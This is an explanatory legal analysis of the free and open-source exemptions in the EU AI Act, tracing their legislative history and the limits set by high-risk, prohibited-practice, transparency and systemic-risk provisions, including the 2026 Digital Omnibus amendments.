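# The open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act and their limits

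## What the Act regulates and how the exemptions entered it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. It covers companies and public bodies that supply AI to the EU market, wherever they are based, and many of those that use it. The Act has two exemptions for free and open-source AI, which is roughly AI that its developers publish for anyone to use, change and share. One excludes open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. The other exempts providers of open general-purpose models from three of their duties.

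### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Suppose a company trains a large language model and puts its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, in a public repository. A second company downloads them, adds a chat window and a search tool, and offers the result to the public as a chatbot. The weights are an AI model. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The chatbot is an AI system, which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. *A Frankenstein-like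 approach* (2023), by the European think tank Open Future, makes the same distinction between ChatGPT, the system, and GPT-4, the model underneath.

The Act's rules for models cover only general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into many different systems. A large language model fits this definition, but a model that only reads X-rays does not and is regulated mainly through the systems that contain it. The definition, in Article 3(63), sets no numerical threshold. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of 18 July 2025 give an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations of training compute.

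Both companies in the example are providers. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. For systems, putting them into service is also enough. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". So giving its weights away does not stop the first company from being a provider. The definition depends on whether it acts commercially, but does not settle when a hobby or university project becomes commercial.

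Whether the chatbot is a high-risk system depends on its use. As a general assistant, it probably is not. If the second company sells a version of it that ranks job applicants, that use counts as recruitment, one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and much heavier duties apply. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Systemic risk is a property of the model, meaning large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through everything built on them. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate further models. A provider whose model passes this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. If the first company's model is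 classified as having systemic risk, its open licence no longer exempts it from any obligations. The chatbot's classification still depends on what people use it for.

| Provision | Track | What it lifts | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems | The whole Act | High-risk systems, prohibited practices, transparency duties under Article 50 |
| Article 53(2) | General-purpose models | Two documentation duties | Models with systemic risk |
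| Article 54(6) | General-purpose models | The duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU | Models with systemic risk |

### The official reasons

The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered passages at the start of an EU law that guide its interpretation but are not binding on their own. In *Recital 102* they wrote that openly licensed software, data and models can contribute to research and innovation and bring growth to the EU economy. They also treated openness as a form of transparency, because a provider that publishes a model's weights and information on its architecture and usage has already disclosed a lot about it. In *Recital 103* they extended the idea of open-source components to data, tools and processes, but excluded components that are sold or otherwise monetised.

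The argument from research and growth would support almost any exemption, however wide. The argument from transparency explains why the model exemption mostly lifts documentation duties, and why some duties remain. *Recital 104* (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data went into training or how the provider respected copyright. Providers of open models must therefore still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The recital adds that openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk.

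The transparency argument has a gap, though. Article 53(1) requires other providers to document their training and testing process and the results of evaluation, but the conditions for the exemption include neither. A provider could publish its weights, a description of the architecture and some usage notes, withhold its test results, and still qualify. Within days of the political agreement, Paul Keller of Open Future warned that open models could "get away with being less transparent" than proprietary ones.

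### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no exemption for open source. It dealt with specific applications of AI and had no chapter on general-purpose models, so developers of open models had few obligations to be exempted from. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on general-purpose systems in its position of December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Parliament then went further and added obligations covering the models themselves.

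Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file. Article 2(5e) of that position exempted "AI components" under free and open-source licences, unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one or one with transparency duties. The same paragraph denied the exemption to foundation models, Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Article 28b imposed duties on providers of these models, expressly including those who released them under open-source licences.

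Parliament's version left it unclear whether a developer who uploaded a foundation model to a public repository had to meet the duties in Article 28b. The article itself suggested that the duties applied. But Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* pointed to Recital 12b, under which uploading open-source components to a public repository should not count as placing them on the market, so a developer could also conclude that the duties did not apply.

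Law and Krier's *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* recorded two views of the exclusion. Critics thought it would harm small developers who depend on open models, while others held that the risk of misuse justified targeted rules. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, worried about the exemption itself. Its *AIA Trilogue Topics* cautioned against a blanket exemption for open components when open source had no clear definition.

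GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others wanted lawmakers to build on Article 2(5e). Their July 2023 paper, which the research group EleutherAI published as *Supporting OS in the AIAct*, asked for an assurance that sharing components in public repositories would not trigger the Act's requirements. For foundation models, it asked for proportionate duties that took open-source development into account, which is much less than full exemption. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* made a similar plea for free and open-source licences and other permissive licences.

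Meta made the boldest request. In September 2023 it gave member states its own 134-page version of the negotiators' working document. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, describes columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and a fourth headed "Meta's suggestion". In that column Meta proposed deleting the sentence that excluded foundation models from the exemption in Article 2(5e), and admitting "similarly permissive licences" alongside free and open-source ones. If negotiators had accepted both changes, a company could have taken a foundation model out of the Act by using a licence that fell short of open source, unless the model reached the market as part of one of the excepted systems.

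By then the three institutions were in trilogue, the closed negotiations that settle the final text of an EU law. On 2 and 3 October the Commission suggested two tiers of rules for foundation models. All models would follow good practice such as documentation and testing, and the most powerful would face additional requirements. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) noted that this resembled what open-source groups had asked for in July. France and Germany opposed any rules on models and wanted the law to regulate only AI systems.

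Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, proposed abolishing exemptions for open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. But in a note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), it asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open models without systemic risk and for open systems that are not high-risk. The draft articles attached to the note did not yet contain one. They set the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the final Act. Because models with systemic risk lose the exemption, lowering the threshold narrowed it.

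On 7 December, with talks still running, Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) reported a leaked compromise that included an open-source exemption. Negotiators reached agreement on 9 December. The compromise wording that Open Future quoted the next week gave models a broader exemption than the final Act does. It exempted open models from the whole Regulation except the two copyright-related duties and the duties for systemic risk. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act instead list the duties from which open models are exempt, and all other duties still apply. For example, the duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3) would not have applied to open models under the December wording, but it does under the Act. Read literally, the December wording would also have exempted open models with systemic risk from the documentation duties, which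 the Act still imposes on them.

The final Act met only some of Meta's requests. It dropped the flat exclusion of foundation models and exempted open general-purpose models from three duties, whereas Meta's edit would have lifted nearly all duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act also omits the phrase "similarly permissive licences", which Meta had requested. Both model exemptions require a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution.

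None of this shows that Meta's lobbying produced the part that matches. Open-source groups had asked for softer treatment of open models two months earlier, and the Commission and several governments had their own reasons to regulate models lightly. Corporate Europe Observatory documented lopsided access to the Commission. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and trade associations. But its report came out in November, before the deal, and cannot establish who influenced this clause.

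A narrower version of Parliament's exemption for open components also survived after Article 2(5e) was dropped. Recital 89 says that developers who publish tools and components other than general-purpose models under an open licence do not have to meet the Act's requirements for suppliers along the AI value chain.

### When the rules apply

The Council gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024. The EU later amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The main purpose was delay, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready and companies could not tell how to demonstrate compliance, as the law firm Cooley explains in its overview of the changes.

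The Omnibus did not change the exemptions. Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) keep their original wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke that shows every insertion and deletion. However, the Omnibus added bans to Article 5 on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply to open-source systems too, because Article 2(12) does not exempt them from Article 5.

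| Date | What applies from then | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; duties on staff AI literacy | Dates unchanged; literacy duty reworded |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50; Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | Dates unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions; machine-readable marking of AI output for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | New bans; four months' grace for marking |
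| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

The exception for high-risk systems would burden open-source developers most, but because of the delay, the duties it brings do not yet apply as of December 2026, while the prohibitions and the transparency duties already do.

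Providers of open models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, although Article 111(3), as adopted, gave providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone for a breach until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

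## The exemption for AI systems and its three exceptions

Article 2(12) begins "This Regulation does not apply", so a system that qualifies is outside the whole Act for both its developer and its users.

To qualify for the exemption in Article 2(12), an AI system must be "released under free and open-source licences". Recital 102 describes these licences as letting people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the work, though the Article does not define them. The exemption covers only systems, so it does not help a developer who publishes weights without the software to run them.

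The exemption ends if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or as one that falls under Article 5 on prohibited practices or Article 50 on transparency. Read literally, this wording removes the exemption from all the Act's duties, not only those that apply to these three categories. An open-source chatbot that falls under Article 50 would then also be subject to Article 4, on the AI literacy of staff. This fits the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which apply Article 4 to all providers and deployers of systems within the scope of Article 50. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

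### High-risk systems

A system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. If a software company publishes a CV-ranking tool on a public repository under an open licence and describes it as a way to shortlist job applicants, the tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The exemption in Article 2(12) therefore does not apply. Under Article 6(3), some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants from their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

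The company is the provider, because it publishes the tool under its own name in the course of its business. It must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and register the tool in an EU database. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe (Osborne, 2025), describes these processes as "significantly beyond typical practices of open source developers". An employer that downloads the tool and screens applicants with it is a deployer. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the tool is being used. If the employer puts its own name on the tool or modifies it substantially, it takes on the provider's duties.

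These duties and the part of Article 6 that makes such a tool high-risk all apply from 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a tool on the market by that date is not subject to the duties until its design changes significantly. If the tool is intended for public authorities, however, its provider must comply by 2 August 2030. An actively maintained open-source project would probably lose this protection at its first major redesign, while an abandoned one could keep it indefinitely.

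### General libraries and suppliers of components

Suppose volunteers publish a library for sorting and comparing documents, and a company later uses it to assess claims for public benefits, which is another use listed in Annex III. If the library is only code that programmers build into their own software, it is a component, not an AI system. The company that builds the system is the provider and must meet the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027.

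The answer is less certain if the volunteers publish a working system, with a trained classifier and an interface. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk. Ruling out those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

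Many open-source project pages describe what the software can do without specifying what it is for. Under the draft test, that could be enough to lose the exemption. The volunteers can avoid this by stating clearly, throughout their documentation, that they do not intend the system for high-risk uses. They do not need to restrict the licence to do so. If a company then uses the system to assess benefit claims, it changes the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system under Article 25(1).

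If the company turns the volunteers' system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) also requires the volunteers, as the first provider, to cooperate with the new provider. This includes supplying documentation and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the volunteers have clearly specified that nobody is to change the system into a high-risk one, which gives them another reason to state its purpose clearly.

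Paragraph 4 requires anyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. A volunteer project with thousands of unknown users could hardly sign such agreements, so the paragraph exempts those who publish "tools, services, processes, or components" under a free and open-source licence. This exemption is separate from the one in Article 2(12) and applies even though the finished system is high-risk. It does not cover general-purpose models, and it does not mention complete AI systems, although suppliers of such systems must also make an agreement under paragraph 4. The limits of this exemption matter more than they did in 2024 because, since the Omnibus, breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 can lead to fines.

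### Transparency duties

Article 50 contains four duties, and all of them have applied since 2 August 2026.

| Provision | System or output | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Article 50(2) | Systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in machine-readable form |
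| Article 50(3) | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to the system |
| Article 50(4) | Deepfakes, and some published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial |

These categories cover much of what people now call AI, including chatbots, voice assistants, coding agents and image generators. Each duty has exceptions, for example when it is obvious that a person is talking to a machine.

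In section 2.4.3 of its transparency guidelines, the European Commission confirms that providers and deployers of open-source systems must comply with Article 50. But providers of open components, including models, have no duties under Article 50 unless the components amount to an AI system. The Commission encourages these providers to build in marking where feasible and proportionate, which would help the companies that use their models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

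The duties for an image generator therefore depend on what its developer publishes. A developer that releases a ready-to-run program under its own name is the provider of a system and must ensure that the program marks its images. A program that was already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the developer publishes only weights, the marking duty falls on whoever builds them into a program or website and offers the result to the public. In both cases, an advertising agency that uses the generator to make a deepfake must label the deepfake.

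The distinction between the two kinds of release is not always clear. Wernick and Meding (2026) note in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* that even an online demonstration may count as an AI system. Many repositories hold both weights and the software needed to run them, and the guidelines do not specifically address this case.

### Prohibited practices and the new bans

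Article 5 prohibits practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. These bans have little relevance to most open-source developers, but the two that the Omnibus added, in force since 2 December 2026, affect anyone who publishes an image generator.

One ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, such as for criminal investigations or for testing whether a system complies with the ban.

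A provider breaches these bans by supplying a system that it intends for such material. It can also breach them without any such intention, if three conditions are met:

- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system;
- users can produce it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can use all of them, but a developer who publishes one for download cannot control what happens on users' computers and must rely mainly on safeguards built in before release.

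Providers must allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only those that need no "significant technical modification", a phrase the Act does not define. Its meaning matters for open generators because users can alter them. A safeguard that any user can switch off in moments would hardly count as reliable prevention. The developer has a much stronger case if defeating the safeguard takes real expertise and effort. It is less clear who is responsible once an expert publishes an altered copy that anyone can use. Whoever publishes that copy under their own name is probably its provider, but an authority might also argue that the original developer should have foreseen it.

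Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. Under recital 12, corrective measures must be reasonable in light of how the provider distributed the system, "such as open-source releases". A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so this probably means repairing the published version and warning users. The recital makes no explicit allowance for open source in the safeguards required at release, which must match the state of the art.

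Deployers breach the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, including by circumventing its safeguards. Someone acting purely privately is not a deployer, so the Act's ban on use does not apply to them, but criminal law may. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

### How much the exemption saves

Two law firms doubt that the exemption for AI systems matters much. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that it "ultimately has little practical effect", because it does not cover the systems that bear most of the Act's obligations. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI #16* says only that it "may have" little practical effect. Osborne calls the exemption irrelevant for low-risk systems such as spam filters, because they have no obligations anyway.

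That is not quite right. The amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, contains several duties for systems outside all three exceptions.

| Provision | Duty without the exemption | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of their staff | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 6(4) | A provider who considers an Annex III system not to be high-risk must document that assessment | 2 December 2027 |
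| Article 49(2), through Article 6(4) | The same provider must register the system in the EU database | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25(2) | The first provider must help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, unless it has ruled out such a change | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

Since July 2026, the literacy duty in Article 4 has required companies only to take measures that support AI literacy, not to ensure a sufficient level of it. A volunteer project without staff has almost nothing to do under this duty, and a company that uses an exempt spam filter probably also uses other AI systems that it applies to.

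The exemption spares developers more work if it also covers documentation and registration. For example, an open-source tool that converts CVs into a common format without scoring them is a recruitment tool, but Article 6(3) probably takes it out of the high-risk class because its task is narrow and procedural. If so, its developer does not place it on the market "as" a high-risk system, and on a literal reading Article 2(12) removes the duties to document and register it. That reading is hard to reconcile with recital 22 of the Omnibus, in which lawmakers simplified registration but called it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The text does not settle the point, and an authority could argue that a developer who relies on Article 6(3) must also meet the documentation and registration duties in Article 6(4).

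The exemption might also disadvantage developers. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers of ordinary AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. If the Act does not apply to an open-source system, its developer may be unable to rely on that permission.

So the law firms are right about the size of the saving. But the open-source groups that lobbied in 2023 also wanted certainty, and Article 2(12) partly provides it for systems. The maintainer of an open spam filter can point to one sentence instead of working through the Act duty by duty. Because that sentence exempts the filter from the whole Regulation, it would also cover any general duty that lawmakers add later, unless they decide otherwise. A developer must still rule out all three exceptions first, and the Commission's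 draft test for broadly applicable systems would make that harder. Osborne warns developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques" and advises them to check each risk category.

### Researchers who publish their systems

Machine learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models. Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen, argue that publishing them can make a researcher a provider under the Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research, but does not mention placing them on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing only before a system is placed on the market. An open licence does not exempt a high-risk system, and systems developed in research on recruitment or education may well be high-risk.

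One could object that publishing the code behind a paper is not a commercial activity and so does not place anything on the market. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules treats occasional supply by charities and hobbyists as non-commercial. Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading of "commercial" that includes professional activity. They argue that a narrow reading would exempt public bodies and so defeat the Act's purpose, since many high-risk uses are in government. The definition of "putting into service" weakens this argument, because it does not require commercial activity and so covers a public authority that builds a system for its own use.

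The European Commission also seems to read the research exemption more generously. Under its transparency guidelines, for example, researchers who place an interactive system on the market to study whether people can tell it from a human need not comply with Article 50(1) and (2). Those duties apply, however, if someone also puts the system into service for other purposes. This makes the exemption less useful for open-source releases, because a free and open-source licence lets anyone use the system for any purpose.

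Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers publish only model weights, or state that they intend the system solely for scientific research, though they question how much protection such a statement would give. They concede that research organisations are unlikely to face enforcement. They worry more that cautious researchers and university legal departments will hold back work that the Act allows them to publish.

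## Which duties providers of open general-purpose models escape and which they keep

A developer who publishes only a model's weights avoids the duties for AI systems, but if the model is general-purpose, Articles 53 and 54 apply to its provider. The provider is the developer who uploads the weights, not the company that hosts the repository. If several organisations jointly have a model built, their coordinator is usually the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). An open release removes three of the provider's duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

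| Provision | Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Technical documentation for authorities | Waived | Applies |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Information for companies that build on the model | Waived | Applies |
| Article 54 | Representative in the EU, for non-EU providers | Waived | Applies |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
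| Article 53(1)(d) | Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Article 53(3) | Cooperation with authorities | Applies | Applies |
| Article 55 | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Does not apply | Applies |

### The waived duties

Under Article 53(1)(a), providers must write technical documentation and show it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) summarises what Annex XI requires the documentation to contain, including the model's architecture, intended tasks and licence; the training methods; the origin of the data and the checks for bias; and the computing power and energy used in training. Providers must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life.

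Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII require providers to give a shorter set of information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. A company that bases a recruitment tool on a language model needs this information to meet its own duties for high-risk systems. If the model is exempt, the company has to work with whatever the provider has published.

Article 25(4) may partly undo this waiver from December 2027, because its open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the developer of an open language model would have to agree in writing with the recruitment company on what information and technical help to provide, even though Article 53(2) lifts the duty to supply documentation. The Act has no rule for reconciling the two provisions.

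Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and answers questions from the AI Office. A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the Act can resign and tell the AI Office why.

### Copyright and training data

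Lawmakers kept the copyright policy and the training summary because a model's weights reveal little about the data behind them. Recital 104, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, specifically mentions the duty to identify and respect reservations of rights. EU copyright law generally allows developers to copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, but lets rights holders opt out by reserving their rights when the mining is not for scientific research. The policy must explain how the provider finds and complies with these opt-outs.

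A provider can use one copyright policy for all its models, but it must publish a separate summary of the training content for each model, using a template from the AI Office. The provider does not have to release the training data itself. A provider that fails to publish a summary breaks the Act but probably keeps the exemption, because the summary is not one of the exemption's conditions.

Providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if that is impossible, if information about the training data no longer exists, or if recovering it would be disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify these cases in their copyright policy and training-data summary. The exception could help volunteer projects with incomplete records of early training runs.

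### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

Once a model has systemic risk, the three waived duties apply again and Article 55 adds heavier ones. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The exemption assumes that publishing weights and usage notes can replace some paperwork. The case for excluding models with systemic risk is that publication does not make their capabilities less dangerous. It can also make the danger harder to control, because the developer cannot take back published weights and users can train the safeguards out of them. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

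Kazeeva cites researchers on both sides. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that open release usually helps defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, but will probably come to favour attackers as models become more capable. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency drew a more favourable lesson from the history of security tools in 2024, writing that security experts generally think open tools do more good than harm, partly because attackers often obtain them anyway.

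Some critics object to how the Act selects models. Jenia Jitsev, a co-founder of the open-data organisation LAION, said that a more capable model is not necessarily more harmful and that regulating by capability has no scientific basis. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz criticised a similar threshold in a Californian bill, arguing that as computing costs fall and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold soon covers many models besides the largest.

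The history of security tools is a better argument against banning open releases than against testing models first. The Act does not ban open releases, but its duty to reduce systemic risks could have an effect similar to a ban. If a provider cannot show that a model stays acceptably safe after users remove its safeguards, it may have to keep the weights private. The cybersecurity duty, which requires the provider to guard the weights, makes sense while the provider is still testing the model before release, but much less once the weights are public.

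The objection to a fixed threshold is sound, but the Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and lets providers argue that a model above it is not among the most advanced. The Commission says in its model guidelines that this group will change as capabilities grow, so an open model from 2024 could cross the threshold and still be too weak by the standards of late 2026 to count. Its provider would have to prove this, for example with benchmark results, and would have to meet all the duties until the Commission agreed. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to declassify a model.

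### Estimating the training compute

Whether an open model is exempt can depend on one estimate. For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The factor is 6 because a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it.

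| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Result for an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Below the indicative threshold of 10^23, so probably no duties under Articles 53 and 54 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, exemption possible |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk, exemption lost |

The smallest model is close to the threshold of 10^23 operations and would cross it if trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Since the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, the model's true training compute could already be slightly above the threshold. The threshold is also only an indication. A model below it still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, while a model that only transcribes speech does not, even at 10^24 operations.

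The 70-billion-parameter model would need almost 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 floating-point operations. But for this higher threshold, providers must count the main training run plus the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they later discard.

Providers that use a larger model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, do not have to count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it private and publish a distilled version that stays below 10^25 floating-point operations and qualifies for the exemption. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as having systemic risk if it proved nearly as capable as the larger one.

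### Changing someone else's model

Anyone can modify an open model, but the Act does not define when doing so makes them a provider. The Commission treats them as one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the compute used to train the original model.

A third of the 70-billion-parameter model's original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, enough for about 5 trillion tokens of further training. A company that fine-tunes all the model's parameters on a billion tokens uses roughly one five-thousandth of that. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present.

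If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit drops to a third of 10^23 operations, which the 70-billion-parameter model reaches after only about 80 billion tokens of further training. Modifiers of open models could easily be in this position, because the providers do not have to publish how much compute or data they used. A developer who wants others to build on a model can prevent this by publishing the compute used to train it.

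Those who modify a model beyond the limit must document only their own changes and the data they added. If they publish the modified model openly, they can presumably use the exemption. They cannot use it if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model then has it too. Its new provider must also notify the Commission.

Under the Commission's indicative rule, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. Removing safeguards usually takes far less, so the person who does it would rarely become the provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that providers of open models with systemic risk should anticipate smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

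### What the exemption is worth

Kazeeva concludes that the exemption for models has little practical value. It concerns only two of the Act's 113 articles, and open developers already publish most of the information it excuses them from supplying. In this account, the exemption mainly benefits providers outside the EU, who no longer need a representative.

Most of the AI Act's 113 articles concern AI systems or public authorities, so the number of articles is a poor measure of the burden on model providers. Article 53(1) places four duties on providers of ordinary general-purpose models, and the open-source exemption removes two of them.

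Whether the claim about publication holds depends on the definition of "open". Kazeeva compares the annexes mainly with the Open Source AI Definition, a standard that requires developers to publish their training code and detailed information about their data. Developers who meet it disclose nearly everything in Annex XI. But the Act requires much less, and the minimum that developers must publish under the guidelines leaves out several important items.

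| Information | Documentation for authorities | Minimum publication for the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not required | Required |
| Architecture | Required | Required |
| Types of input and output | Required | Required |
| Tools and instructions for integration | Required | Required |
| Training methods and design choices | Required | Not listed |
| Origin and selection of data, checks for bias | Required | Not listed, though the training summary covers part |
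| Computing power, training time and energy use | Required | Not listed |
| Testing process and evaluation results | Required | Not listed |

The minimum also includes the model's capabilities and limitations, and the information must be clear and specific enough for people to use and modify the model. An authority might infer that this requires some details of training, but the guidelines do not list them.

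The exemption therefore helps the most transparent developers least, because they have already published the material, and helps those who release weights with a short description most. Kazeeva's own worry that the Act will encourage "openish" models makes sense only if the exemption benefits the companies that make them. Even fully open developers gain something, since they do not have to maintain the information in the form that Annex XI prescribes.

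Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative, which only applied to non-EU providers. Providers in the EU never needed one because authorities can reach them directly, so the exemption does not leave them with more paperwork than their foreign competitors. European providers who publish only the minimum also save work under Article 53(2), so Kazeeva goes too far in concluding that the Act is in practice "fully applicable" to them.

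Kazeeva's argument about enforcement is stronger. An open model from abroad can reach millions of European users even if nobody in the EU has to answer for it. If its provider has no copyright policy, the AI Office has to pursue a company that may have no office, staff or assets in the EU. The representative is less necessary when documentation is waived, because there are fewer files to keep, but somebody still has to account for the two remaining duties.

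### How open-source groups and companies responded

In Linux Foundation Europe's April 2025 guide, Osborne welcomed the Act's recognition of the value of open source, but feared that many developers did not know the duties could apply to them or which licences would qualify. The foundation asked for clearer advice and more open tools for testing models. It also credited open-source advocates with a small success in the third draft of the code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act. That draft no longer required providers to have an acceptable use policy.

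Hugging Face, which runs a large repository of open models, published its own guide for developers. Drawing on that guide, Osborne observed that model cards, the short descriptions that accompany many models, are already common. That supports Kazeeva's view for basic documentation, but model cards vary widely and many don't describe the training data. Mozilla focused on the training summary, which providers of open models must still produce. In 2024, it and Open Future proposed a detailed template for the summary.

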